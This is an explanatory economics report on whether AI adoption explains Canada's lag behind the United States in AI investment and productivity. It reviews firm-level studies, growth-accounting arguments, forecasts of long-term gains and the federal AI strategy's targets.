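The best argument for blaming slow adoption is that AI use attracts investment, so weak investment is itself a result of slow adoption. Firms that rely on AI buy software, hire people to adapt it and rent computing. Some want that computing nearby, for speed or to keep their data in the country, and companies look for customers when deciding where to build data centres. If Canadian firms are hesitant to use AI, Canada gets fewer data centres and its software companies sell less. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's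 *Canada Doesn’t Need to Win the AI Race* makes a related policy argument that spending on domestic computing pays off only where firms can use it. ITIF's *Canada’s AI Strategy Rightly Targets Adoption, but Funding Alone Won’t Get Results* (2026) also puts adoption first. Lawrence Zhang, ITIF's head of Canadian policy, blames a failure to turn research into widespread business use.

Slower adoption is a plausible cause, but its effect is too small to explain most of the difference. Suppose Canadian AI investment rose in proportion to the share of businesses using AI. If that share were a quarter higher, at 24%, the net contribution of investment would rise from at most 0.07% of GDP to at most 0.09%. To match the American 0.3%, over 80% of Canadian businesses would have to use AI, more than four times the actual share.

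The true relationship could be stronger, because computing demand depends on how heavily firms use AI, and one bank may use more AI than 10,000 shops. But heavier use also means more imports. Canadian firms can rent computing from American data centres, and a data centre in Canada would still use imported servers.

The timing also fits poorly with the reply. Alexopoulos said that AI-related investment by the top American technology firms doubled from about US$200 billion in 2024 to US$400 billion in 2025. For most of that period, fewer than a tenth of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services. The technology firms were building more for expected customers and for training new models than for businesses already using AI. Alexopoulos mostly describes investment leading to adoption, since more data centres should make AI cheaper, which should encourage Canadian businesses to use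 it.

Germany is further evidence that local use is not the main thing drawing AI investment. According to figures that Geist says the Canadian government relied on, 26% of German businesses use AI, compared with 18% in France. Yet private AI investment per worker is higher in France than in Germany, and nearly three times as high in Canada as in Germany. The German and French adoption rates are only roughly comparable with the Canadian one, because they exclude firms with fewer than ten employees.

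Slower adoption is a more plausible explanation over a longer period. Canada's long-standing shortfall in software investment might have left it with fewer cloud companies and fewer sites ready for data centres when the AI boom began. Slow adoption of earlier technologies would then be part of the explanation, even if Canadian firms have taken up AI as quickly as American ones.

### Evidence that could settle the question

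A survey with the same question in both countries would show whether Canada has an adoption gap at all. Weighting firms by what they produce would help show whether any gap is in the large firms that matter most for GDP. The survey could also cover how many hours staff spend using AI, how much firms pay for it and which tasks they have reorganized.

If the American advantage comes from using AI, it should appear in industries that use AI but don't build it, such as insurance and law, and it should be largest where American firms lead Canadian ones most in AI use. If it comes from building infrastructure for AI, it should be mostly in construction, electrical work, computer equipment and data processing. If insurers adopted AI equally fast in both countries but the industry grew faster in one, that would be evidence against adoption as the cause.

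Researchers would need to follow the same firms over time to measure the effect of AI use directly. Statistics Canada could link survey answers about AI use to tax records, then compare how output changed at firms that started using AI and at similar firms that did not. The records would have to show what firms paid for AI and whether the supplier was abroad, because a firm could appear to benefit while most of the value went to an American company.

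Testing whether AI use attracts investment requires different records, such as data-centre operators' customer lists. If new Canadian centres sell mostly to Canadian firms and open where those firms have increased their use of AI, demand from Canadian businesses is attracting investment. Canadian adoption has little to do with the investment if the centres sell mostly to American technology companies and open where electricity is cheap.

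The simplest test may be to wait until spending on data centres levels off. If construction is the main cause of the American advantage in growth, that advantage should then fade. If American firms keep growing faster, especially in industries that use AI heavily, the case that adoption explains the gap will be much stronger than it is now.

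## Whether AI makes Canadian firms more productive

Canadian firms that use AI are more productive than firms that don't, but there is no good evidence that AI is the reason. Most of the difference disappears once economists account for how productive the firms already were and what other technology they used. The Canadian studies mostly cover the years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether current tools help. Newer studies from Europe and the United States find gains, most of them small.

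### The 16.8% advantage

The main Canadian evidence comes from linking survey responses about AI use to firms' business records. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarizes one such study, by an economist at the agency and another at the federal industry department. The study combined the 2019 and 2021 rounds of the Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use. The summary gives no sample size, but *Waiting for Takeoff* (Vu, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 14,127 enterprises in the 2019 round and 15,683 in the 2021 round.

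The economists compared the labour productivity of AI users with that of other firms, then repeated the comparison while holding more characteristics constant:

| What the comparison holds constant | Productivity advantage of AI users |
|---|---|
| Industry, size, age, capital intensity, ownership and international trade | 16.8% |
| All of these, plus productivity before adopting AI | 10.2% |
| All of these, plus research and development, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and computer training | 5.1%, not statistically significant |

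AI users' productivity advantage falls from 16.8% to 10.2% after accounting for earlier productivity, so about two-fifths of it reflects AI users having been more productive to begin with. Also accounting for other technology and training reduces the advantage to 5.1%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The true effect may still be positive. The summary gives no margin of error, but a 95% confidence interval centred on 5.1% that includes zero must also reach at least 10.2%. The data are therefore compatible with AI having no effect and with AI raising a firm's productivity by 10%.

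### Productive firms choose AI

The shrinking advantage is a sign of *selection*, meaning that firms that are already productive adopt AI, rather than AI making firms productive. Suppose that in 2020 one trucking company produces $120 per hour worked and another produces $100, and the first starts using AI. By 2022 both have improved by 2.5%, to $123 and $102.50. A researcher who looks only at 2022 will find that the AI user is 20% more productive, although AI has made no difference.

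Selection of this kind is very likely in Canada. According to Statistics Canada, firms that used data analytics were 15.0 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did not, and firms with advanced robotics were 8.1 points more likely. These differences are large, given that only 3.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2021 (cited in Vu et al.). A firm with robots and a data team was probably well run before it adopted AI, and neither the survey nor the business records measure management quality directly.

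Even the 5.1% could therefore be too high. It could also be too low if firms moved to cloud computing or trained their staff in order to use AI, because holding those changes constant leaves out the part of AI's benefit that comes through them.

The economists also found no significant link between AI use and short-term productivity growth, which is a further reason to doubt that AI caused the advantage. If AI had recently made firms more productive than their rivals, their productivity should have grown faster during that time. Firms that adopted AI well before 2019 might have made their gains too early to show up, but there can't have been many of them.

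Statistics Canada interprets the results as a sign that AI works best alongside other investments. Zhang (2026), in *Canada’s AI Strategy Focuses on the Wrong Firms*, similarly concludes that gains come from the interaction between AI and what a firm has already built. This may well be true, but the three comparisons don't test it, because the advantage would shrink just as much if data analytics made firms productive and AI did nothing. A test would need to check whether firms with both AI and data analytics do better than the separate effects of the two would predict.

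*AI Adoption and Its Impact on Business Performance* (Li and Liu, 2025), an earlier version of the study by the same economists, added a 2023 survey round and used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection to its productivity. The instrument was the share of computing jobs in the firm's industry in 2011. By this method, AI raised the level of productivity, especially in large and young firms, but had no significant effect on annual growth and little effect over two to three years. In a robustness check, the effect on the level became negative and insignificant. The instrument is also questionable, because industries that employed many programmers in 2011 may have become more productive for other reasons, such as better ordinary software.

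Vu and colleagues, at the Canadian policy institute the Dais, followed individual firms instead. More than 2,000 firms had answered both the 2019 and 2021 surveys, so the researchers could compare those that started using AI in between with those that had not. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares changes in productivity rather than levels, so it would correctly show no effect in the trucking example. The AI adopters were 10% to 35% more productive than other firms both before and after adoption, but adopting AI did not make their productivity grow faster. In the main model, their productivity growth was significantly higher in 2020 and significantly lower in 2021 and 2022, while the alternative models found no significant effect on growth.

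The method assumes that without AI, both groups would have followed the same trend. This may not hold, because in the main model the adopters were already growing significantly faster in 2017, at least two years before they started using AI. The researchers also based their margins of error on just three size groups, which tends to make estimates look more precise than they are. The negative result for 2022 is therefore weak evidence that AI did harm. Still, two Canadian research teams used several methods, and neither found a reliable boost to growth.

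### Evidence from other countries

Experiments can avoid selection bias by randomly choosing who gets to use AI. In experiments that Wyonch lists, professionals completed writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and software developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Wyonch also cites a review that found an average productivity gain of 17% across studies of generative AI in particular tasks or departments.

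The gain for a whole firm is much smaller, because most jobs include plenty of work that AI doesn't speed up. If employees spend a tenth of their hours on tasks where AI makes them 17% more productive, they save about 1.5% of their time. The firm then has to find useful work to fill that time.

The most favourable recent result for whole firms comes from Europe. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It finds that AI raised labour productivity by 4% at the European firms that adopted it, with no short-term effect on employment. Medium and large firms gained the most.

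To deal with selection, the economists used AI adoption among comparable American firms as their instrument. A Spanish manufacturer might adopt AI because it is unusually well managed, but its management doesn't affect how many similar American manufacturers adopt it. The estimate could still be wrong if something else, such as better industrial software, made the same kinds of firms more productive on both sides of the Atlantic. The estimate is better evidence of cause and effect than the 16.8% Canadian figure, but it doesn't cover Canada.

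Executives report smaller gains. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries to choose from broad ranges, then counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. Their answers implied that AI had raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29% over three years. That average includes firms that don't use AI. Among firms that do, the gain was about 0.4%. In Britain, information and communications firms reported the largest gains, at 0.8%. More productive British firms were also more likely to use AI, even when the economists accounted for size, wages and industry, so selection is a problem in Britain as well as in Canada.

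*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States around the end of 2025. It asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get the change in revenue per worker. The average gain was 0.6% in 2025 alone, about twice what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years.

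Some of that difference may come from how the surveys turned answers into numbers, since Baslandze and colleagues counted an increase of "1 to 5%" as 3%. Neither survey has a comparison group, so both rely on executives' guesses about what would have happened without AI. Both surveys also measure revenue or sales rather than value added, so they don't subtract the cost of AI subscriptions.

### From firms to GDP

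A simple formula turns gains at firms into a gain in GDP:

Gain in GDP = AI users' share of output × average gain caused by AI

Suppose firms that use AI produce 25% of Canada's output and AI makes them 2% more productive, with no change in hours worked. GDP is then 0.5% higher than it would be without AI. If the gain builds up evenly over three years, AI adds about 0.17 percentage points a year to growth. After that, AI adds nothing more to growth unless other firms adopt it or existing users find better ways to use it.

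The result depends equally on both numbers:

| AI users' share of output | Gain of 0.4% | Gain of 2% | Gain of 4% | Gain of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The 0.4% column is close to what executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues, and the 4% column matches the European working paper. With a 25% share, a 0.4% gain would add 0.03 percentage points a year to Canada's growth, which is far too little to notice because Statistics Canada regularly revises its data by more than that. A 4% gain would add about a third of a percentage point a year over three years, a large improvement when Canada's labour productivity has been growing by 0.45% a year.

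Nobody has measured how much of Canada's output comes from businesses that use AI. These businesses make up 19.2% of all businesses, but their share of output is probably higher because large firms use AI more. Zhang notes that businesses with fewer than 100 employees make up 98.2% of Canadian employers, and that large firms are about twice as productive per hour as small ones. A rise in the adoption rate could therefore come almost entirely from small firms and add little to GDP.

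The formula also shows why selection matters. Multiplying the 25% share by the 16.8% advantage would imply that AI raised Canada's GDP by 4.2%. But Canadian labour productivity has been growing by only about 1.4% over three years, so without AI it would have had to fall by almost 3%, which is hard to believe. The 5.1% estimate would give a gain of 1.3%.

An accurate estimate of AI's effect on individual firms may still be wrong for the country as a whole. If AI helps one insurer win $10 million of business from another, a study that compares the two will find a large benefit, even though Canadians are buying no more insurance than before. Conversely, if firms that use AI start selling better or cheaper services to firms that don't, both groups may become more productive, and a comparison between them will miss part of the gain.

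### More capital or better methods

Labour productivity can rise because each worker has more equipment and software, which is *capital deepening*. It can also rise because firms get more out of the labour and capital they already have, which economists call *multifactor productivity*. A standard formula separates them:

Growth in labour productivity = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in multifactor productivity

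Capital deepening raises labour productivity by the growth in capital per worker multiplied by α, capital's share of income, which is often about 0.3. If capital per worker grows by 5%, capital deepening raises labour productivity by 1.5%. If labour productivity grows by 2%, the other 0.5 percentage points are growth in multifactor productivity. Multifactor productivity is whatever remains after this calculation, so it includes measurement errors as well as better ways of working.

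A country can't rely on capital deepening indefinitely, because a second computer usually helps an employee less than the first one did, and computers wear out. Better methods can keep producing gains without more equipment.

TD Economics argues that AI's early productivity gains in the United States have come mainly from capital deepening. In the fourth quarter of 2025, real US investment in information processing equipment was about 28% higher than a year earlier, and investment in computers was 72% higher. Data-centre construction starts rose by about 190% in 2025, though the computers in a data centre can't be used until it opens. These figures show an investment boom, but they don't show how much of the growth in productivity came from it.

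At the typical American firm, capital deepening seems to matter much less. Baslandze and colleagues applied the formula to their survey answers and found that capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the expected gain from AI in 2026. Most firms rent AI rather than buying equipment for it. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. These findings are compatible with TD's argument, because a few technology companies own most of the data centres that everyone else uses.

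The European working paper attributes its 4% gain to capital deepening and notes that employment did not fall. Steady employment shows that firms didn't raise output per worker by cutting staff, but it doesn't show whether they bought more equipment or found better ways to work.

The United States can also raise its productivity by supplying AI, because data centres produce a lot with few permanent workers. Canada is a net importer of computing, so its gain would have to come mostly from how its firms use AI.

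TD's economists expect lasting gains to depend on better data, skills and reorganized work, partly because people need to check what AI produces. A lawyer might once have spent three hours writing a contract. If AI drafts it in a minute but the lawyer then spends three hours checking it, the firm saves no time until it finds a faster way to check. TD expects the earliest gains in work such as software development, where errors are easy to find and fix.

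Preparing data and connecting systems can cost a small firm nearly as much as a larger one, even though the small firm will use the data and systems far less. In a Business Development Bank of Canada survey that Zhang cites, 25% of AI users with one to four employees said AI had reduced their costs, compared with 41% of those with 100 or more. The need for firms to cooperate can also be an obstacle. In construction, TD sees the most potential in applications such as shared digital models of buildings, which require architects, engineers and contractors to use compatible systems.

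TD's argument is plausible but relies heavily on the history of earlier technologies. The European working paper offers some direct support, finding that investment in software, data and training helps firms get more out of AI. The Canadian study didn't test how AI and other investments work together, so it can't confirm this.

### The productivity J-curve

In the productivity J-curve, named for its shape on a graph, reorganizing lowers measured productivity before raising it. TD Economics cites the paper that set out the theory, *The Productivity J-Curve* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

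Consider a firm with 100 employees and $10 million of output a year. It takes five of them off their normal work for a year to organize data, write new procedures and train colleagues to use AI. The firm produces $500,000 less for customers, but the new data and skills are worth $500,000 to it. Statisticians record the loss but not the investment. The next year, the five employees return to their usual jobs:

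| | Before | While reorganizing | Afterwards, if AI helps | Afterwards, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees doing normal work | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured output | $10.0 million | $9.5 million | $10.3 million | $10.0 million |
| Uncounted investment | $0 | $0.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Change in measured productivity from the year before | | −5% | +8.4% | +5.3% |

If AI helps, the firm's measured productivity first falls by 5% and then rises by 8.4%. But if the uncounted investment is included, the firm produced $10 million in each of the first two years and 3% more in the third. The official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. The same can happen to figures for a whole economy if many firms reorganize at once.

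Wyonch applies the J-curve to Canada, arguing that firms first use a new technology to replace an old one and see larger gains only later, when they rethink how they work. Electricity arrived in the 1880s but did not transform manufacturing until the 1920s, after factories had redesigned their layouts around electric motors. Wyonch places AI in the early, replacement stage. Of the Canadian businesses using AI in 2025, 89.4% reported that it had not changed their employment, which would fit that view.

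Wyonch also uses the theory to explain why so many AI trials fail. About 60% of companies in one study had evaluated custom or enterprise AI systems, but only 5% had put one into regular use. Firms may learn from failed trials and do better next time, but they may also give up, as Wyonch acknowledges.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. In the table, the first two columns are the same whether AI eventually helps or not, so neither a fall in productivity nor the absence of a gain shows which outcome to expect. Statistics Canada warns against a pessimistic reading of its results because benefits often take time. That is a good reason not to dismiss AI, but it isn't evidence that the benefits will come. Examples such as electricity can also mislead, because people remember the technologies that succeeded and forget many that didn't.

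Baslandze and colleagues see signs of a J-curve in their survey. Executives reported larger productivity gains from AI in 2025 than their answers about revenue and employment implied. The reported gains were close to those implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026, which could mean that revenue takes about a year to catch up. But the same executives supplied both sets of numbers, and general overoptimism about AI would produce much the same pattern. Actual revenue for 2026 will be a better test because it doesn't depend on their expectations.

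Some evidence points to a real dip and recovery. Li and Liu cite a study of American manufacturers in which AI use was associated with worse performance in the short run, but with improvement over time and among early adopters. They say their Canadian data don't yet cover enough time to test for this pattern, known as a J-curve.

With longer records, economists could check whether Canadian firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2021 have since grown faster than similar firms that didn't. The J-curve predicts that they eventually will, with the earliest adopters improving first. For a fair test, supporters of the J-curve would need to say in advance how long this should take, because almost any result would be consistent with a wait of 40 years, as with electricity.

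It would also help to record how much each firm spends on data, training and reorganization. If the theory is right, firms that invest the most in these should see the largest dip in productivity and later the largest gain. Firms that only buy a subscription should see little of either. If AI isn't useful to the heavy investors, their productivity will at best return to its starting level.

Many firms may have invested too little for a J-curve to explain their lack of gains. The median small firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected to spend US$12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm US$300,000. These amounts probably exclude much of the staff time spent learning and reorganizing. But a firm that has bought a few subscriptions and otherwise works as before has made no unmeasured investment that could raise its productivity later.

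Another clue is that few Canadian businesses seem to have given up on AI because it failed them. Among those with no plans to use it in 2025, only 1.5% gave Statistics Canada disappointing earlier use as the reason, according to Wyonch. That is about 1% of all businesses, compared with the 12.2% that had used AI in the previous year. Some businesses, though, may keep paying for a cheap subscription that does little for their output.

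## How large the long-term gains for Canada could be

The more cautious projections imply that AI will raise Canada's GDP by 1.5% to 4% within about a decade, and the most optimistic go as high as 12%. Even the low end is far more than AI has added so far. All these figures depend on assumptions about how much work AI will help with and how much it will save, because economists have not yet found a reliable gain at Canadian firms.

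### The Bank of Canada's estimate

The Bank of Canada's *Potential output and the nominal neutral rate of interest* (2026) forecasts that AI will add an average of 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in potential output. Potential output is the most the economy can sustainably produce with inflation at 2%.

Chernoff, Houle and colleagues (2026), in *Potential output in Canada*, explain where the 0.2 points come from. They are economists on the Bank's staff, and they multiply four numbers:

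Gain in multifactor productivity = 0.29 × 0.45 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.02, or 2% over ten years

Tasks that AI could affect make up 29% of GDP, and using AI is profitable for 45% of them, so firms use it in about 13% of the economy. AI cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27%. Labour accounts for 57% of costs, so total costs fall by about 15%. Saving 15% on 13% of the economy gives a total gain of 2%, which the economists spread evenly over ten years.

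The assumption that AI is profitable for 45% of the tasks is in the middle range of published estimates, which include 23% and 60%. Using 23% would lower the ten-year gain to 1%. The staff's optimistic case uses 60% and raises the saving in labour costs from 27% to 40%, which doubles the gain to 4%. Only the 29% and 57% figures come from research on Canada. The 27% figure matches a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, so it reflects older AI tools, and better ones could save more.

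Even if the Bank is right, the gain from AI will be hard to detect. The Bank expects labour productivity to grow by about 1.4% a year from 2026 to 2028, up from 0.45% recently, but AI accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of that growth. Most of the growth comes from capital deepening, since slower population growth leaves more equipment for each worker. A recovery in Canadian productivity over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect. Chernoff and colleagues also expect US tariffs to reduce potential growth by 0.2 points a year through 2028, which would cancel the gain from AI.

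### Scotiabank's three scenarios

In June 2026, Lalonde, Gervais and Omran (2026), in *The AI Shock*, used Scotiabank's model of the two economies to compare three possible futures. Each result is a difference from the bank's ordinary forecast:

| | Productivity rises smoothly | Productivity rises, with layoffs | AI shares fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity growth | +0.5 points a year in the US and +0.3 in Canada, for five years | The same | Slightly lower |
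| US GDP | +3% by 2032 | +3% by 2032, after a slower start | −2% by the end of 2027 |
| Canadian GDP | +1.5% by 2032 | −0.3% at first, then +1.5% by 2032 | −1.75% by the end of 2027 |
| Inflation in both countries | Little change at first, then lower | Lower, by more | Lower |
| Interest rates | Almost unchanged in the US, briefly 0.25 points lower in Canada | Lower, especially in the US | Lower |

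Inflation falls in all three scenarios. When productivity rises, the economy can produce more than people are ready to buy, which holds prices down. In the smooth scenario, building data centres adds to demand and delays this effect, more so in the United States because it is building more. Layoffs add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to unemployment in both countries, so households spend less and inflation falls further. In the last scenario, share prices drop by about 20% in the United States and 15% in Canada, borrowing costs rise, and consumers and businesses lose confidence.

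The economists present these as illustrations, not forecasts, and consider the smooth scenario fairly unlikely. They also chose the smaller gain for Canada mostly by judgment. They cite an International Monetary Fund index of readiness for AI, on which Canada scores 0.71 and the United States 0.77. Scaling the American gain of 0.5 points by those scores would give Canada 0.46. They chose 0.3 instead because Canada invests less in AI and has had weaker productivity growth. That choice is reasonable, but because the smaller gain is an assumption of the model, the model isn't evidence that Canada will gain less.

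In Scotiabank's scenarios, Canada gets half of the American gain in the good ones and almost 90% of the American loss in the bad one. A Canadian firm has to use AI well to benefit from it, but a fall in American share prices and spending would hurt Canada whether its firms used AI or not. The loss would probably be temporary, though, while a productivity gain could last. Scotiabank's crash, which includes a loss of confidence and weaker productivity, is also much worse than the one in Furman's model, where the end of the American boom lowers US GDP by about three-quarters of a percent over two years.

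### Larger projections

In *Canada's AI Economy* (2025), the Conference Board of Canada, a research organization, projects a much larger gain of 17.1% in labour productivity over 20 years if AI is fully integrated. That is about 0.8% a year, compounded. If this came on top of recent growth of 0.45% a year, productivity would grow nearly three times as fast as it does now.

"Full integration" is a demanding assumption when only about a fifth of Canadian businesses use AI at all. The Conference Board took the 17.1% from another of its studies, then still unpublished, and the briefing doesn't explain the calculation. Microsoft Canada, which sells AI services, helped pay for the briefing. The Conference Board also cites $185 billion in economic value, but that figure comes from a separate report by Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture, so it doesn't confirm the 17.1%.

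Wyonch cites projections for the G7 countries under three scenarios. In these, 32% to 62% of Canadian firms use AI intensively in their core business within ten years, adding 0.35 to 1.13 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Only 2% to 6% of G7 firms were recently using AI that way, so reaching 62% would take at least a tenfold increase. Canada ranks second in the G7 for projected adoption but only third or fourth for projected productivity growth. Germany is projected to adopt slightly less AI than Canada but gain more from it in two of the three scenarios.

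Desjardins considers what would happen if AI raised productivity as much as the early internet did. In the United States, labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year from 1986 to 1995, 3.1% in the next decade, and 1.5% in the decade after that. In Canada, growth rose from 0.8% to 1.9%, then fell to 0.7%. Desjardins estimates the effect only for the United States, where GDP per person would grow by about 3.1% a year. If Canada's productivity growth again rose by 1.1 percentage points for ten years, its labour productivity would be about 11.5% higher than otherwise by the end.

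The projections are easier to compare as yearly additions to growth:

| Projection for Canada | Added to growth each year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff and colleagues, main estimate | 0.2 points | 2% |
| Chernoff and colleagues, optimistic case | 0.4 points | 4% |
| Lalonde and colleagues | 0.3 points, for five years | 1.5% (by 2032) |
| G7 projections in Wyonch | 0.35 to 1.13 points | 3.6% to 12% |
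| Conference Board of Canada | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Repeat of the internet era, from Desjardins' data | 1.1 points | 11.5% |

Some of these projections are for GDP and others for productivity, but the percentages are comparable if people work the same number of hours. The higher ones require AI to help Canada's economy roughly as much as the internet era did. That could happen, since AI is improving quickly, but most forecasters expect less even for the United States. Desjardins collected forecasts in which AI adds 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth, whereas productivity growth there rose by 1.6 points in the internet era. Its economists see no reason to think that another technology boom would close Canada's productivity gap with the United States.

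### The Bank of Canada and BMO

Insurance Journal's *Bank of Canada Sees AI as Possible Boost to Country’s Ailing Productivity* (2026) described Michelle Alexopoulos's May 2026 speech as optimistic, but her optimism was conditional. She said the size of the gain depends on whether AI is a *general-purpose technology*, like electricity or computers. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions. She thinks AI has many of these features but not yet all of them, and that it could still turn out to be a powerful tool for a limited set of tasks.

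Alexopoulos cites a survey by the job site Indeed in which 57% of Canadians who use AI at work said it saved them one to two hours a day, and 22% said three to five hours. Many said they spent the time on other tasks or on doing better work, which she takes as a sign that AI had made them more productive.

These answers suggest much larger gains than firms report. If we take the middle of each range and assume that everyone else saved nothing, the average user saved about 1.7 hours of an eight-hour day, or more than a fifth. In the best recent studies, firms that use AI have gained between 0.4% and 4%. People may overestimate the time they save, and they spend some of it on things that never reach a customer. Alexopoulos noted that some workers used it to improve their work-life balance, which benefits them but doesn't raise GDP. Canadian HR Reporter's *How can AI truly boost productivity?*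 covers an estimate that small and medium-sized businesses save slightly over an hour a day. If they put half of that into valuable work, it could add nearly $13 billion to GDP, or about 0.4%.

Douglas Porter, chief economist at the bank BMO, expects a smaller payoff from AI than its enthusiasts do. He was responding to Carolyn Rogers, a Bank of Canada official who had urged small and medium-sized businesses to invest in AI and compared it to the internet. According to Better Dwelling's *Canada’s Productivity Crisis Is The Norm, AI Gains Are Overhyped*, Porter pointed out that growth in Canada's GDP per person has been slowing for decades, except briefly in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He expects AI to bring "a much milder version of that episode" over the next ten years.

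GDP per person is an imperfect measure of productivity, because it also rises when more people have jobs. But the labour productivity figures from Desjardins show the same brief surge, so Porter is right that the internet did not permanently speed up growth. It may still have left Canada permanently richer, because the extra output from the boom years did not disappear when productivity growth returned to roughly its old rate after 2005.

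Porter and the Bank also disagree less than their speeches and headlines suggest. The Bank's estimate of 0.2 points a year is less than a fifth of the increase in the internet era, so it could fairly be called a much milder version of that increase. Chernoff and colleagues justify their cautious estimate by citing Canada's weak response to earlier computing technology. Porter gives no figure, so it is unclear whether he expects a smaller gain than the Bank does.

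### When AI replaces workers

Any gain from AI also depends on what happens to the people it replaces. Suppose 100 people produce $10 million of goods a year, and AI then lets 90 of them produce the same amount. Ignoring the cost of the AI, the outcome depends on the other ten:

| The ten displaced workers | GDP | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Find no work | $10.0 million (no change) | $111,000 (+11%) |
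| Find jobs where each produces $60,000 | $10.6 million (+6%) | $106,000 (+6%) |
| Find jobs where each produces $100,000 | $11.0 million (+10%) | $110,000 (+10%) |

Output per worker rises most when the ten stay unemployed, because the measure counts only people with jobs. Productivity figures can therefore look good even when the result for the country is poor, so they are worth checking against employment.

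Alexopoulos argues that Canada will have jobs for displaced workers, because retirements and slower population growth could leave some industries short of workers. Chernoff and colleagues also expect population growth to slow, with growth in the working-age population falling from 1.4% in 2025 to an average of 0.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. But a laid-off bookkeeper would need years of training to fill a nursing vacancy. In the staff's pessimistic case, AI raises unemployment by up to 0.3 percentage points and takes 0.1 points a year off potential growth, or half of the expected gain.

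Canada has so far shown little sign of large job losses from AI. Alexopoulos cited Statistics Canada's 2025 survey, in which almost 90% of businesses using AI reported no effect on staffing. About 6% reported a decrease and about 4% said AI had created jobs.

The survey counts businesses, not workers, so a bank that cut 1,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that hired one person. Total employment could therefore have risen even if more businesses reported cuts than new jobs, or the reverse. The percentages also cover only the 12% of businesses that were using AI, so the 6% of them that made cuts were under 1% of all businesses. Any jobs lost at competitors that didn't use AI are left out.

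A firm that hires fewer graduates may also report no change. Desjardins cites American research which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Desjardins finds the Canadian evidence mixed.

Steady staffing doesn't necessarily mean productivity has risen either, because a firm with the same number of employees has become more productive only if it produces more. Wyonch notes that 15.1% of businesses using AI said it had not reduced their employees' tasks at all, and 47.2% said only a little. Some of the 90% may have kept all their staff because AI had changed very little.

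### How much of the gain Canada would keep

Canadian firms rent most of their AI from American suppliers, so part of any gain will leave the country, and how much depends largely on price. Suppose an AI service lets a Canadian manufacturer produce an extra $15 million a year with the same staff and materials. If only one company sells such a service, it could charge $14 million and leave Canada with $1 million. If several companies compete and the service costs $3 million to run, the price might fall to around $4 million and leave Canada with $11 million.

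The manufacturer may not keep the $11 million, because its competitors can buy the same service and cut their prices. The benefit stays in Canada as cheaper goods if the manufacturer's customers are Canadian, but much of it goes to foreign customers if the manufacturer exports most of what it makes.

Canada also keeps more of the payment if the supplier's data centre is in Canada. Canadians who own shares in the American supplier get a little of the profit back wherever the data centre is.

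The federal government is worried about this outflow. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), it complains that small firms developing AI rely on foreign cloud companies, "sending Canadian dollars offshore", and notes that nearly 70% of startups led by Canadians end up with headquarters abroad. A company with headquarters abroad still contributes to Canada's GDP if its engineers stay in Toronto or Montreal, but jobs and profits often follow the headquarters.

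Buying Canadian computing is not always better for GDP, because a firm that pays twice as much for it may use less and gain less. Lalonde and colleagues assume that Canadian firms can get the computing they need because they can import it from the United States. Renting computing from abroad sends part of the gain out of Canada, but many firms would gain nothing without it.

### The federal strategy

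The Canadian government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12% in spring 2025. By spring 2026 the share was 19.2%. Reaching 60% from there would take an increase of about five percentage points a year, slower than the recent pace of six to seven.

The pace of adoption may not last. In summer 2026, about 42% of Canadian businesses had no plans to use AI and considered it irrelevant to what they produce. Even if every other business adopted it, only about 58% would be using it. To hit the target, the government needs to persuade some of the remaining owners that AI is relevant to them, or wait for AI products that are. It calls this a "translation problem" and plans to offer examples and advice suited to each industry.

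The main measures for business are:

- C$500 million in financing from the Business Development Bank of Canada to help small and medium-sized firms bring AI into their operations.
- C$500 million for regional agencies that support adoption and the sale of Canadian AI products.
- C$700 million to give smaller firms affordable computing in Canada.
- C$500 million for a fund that invests in promising Canadian AI companies, sometimes in exchange for part ownership.

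The government also plans to build a public supercomputer, offer free AI training, and buy more from Canadian technology companies. It is negotiating partnerships for large data centres that could provide 850 megawatts of computing by 2030. With investment "in the tens of billions", they could grow to 2.3 gigawatts. Spending C$30 billion over five years would add about C$1.5 billion a year to GDP during construction, or roughly 0.05%, if three-quarters of the money went to imports.

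The strategy promises to support a 3% increase in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion". But Canada's GDP is about C$3.3 trillion a year, so 3% is about C$100 billion. The $200 billion could be a total over several years, but the strategy doesn't specify a period. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* repeats the $200 billion but leaves out the 3%.

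It is also unclear how much of the 3% would come from the strategy. The government expects AI to raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Even at 0.3% a year, productivity would be 3% higher after ten years without the strategy. The range closely matches the G7 projections that Wyonch cites, in which up to 62% of Canadian enterprises adopt AI. The government could therefore meet both its adoption target and its GDP goal even if its programs made no difference.

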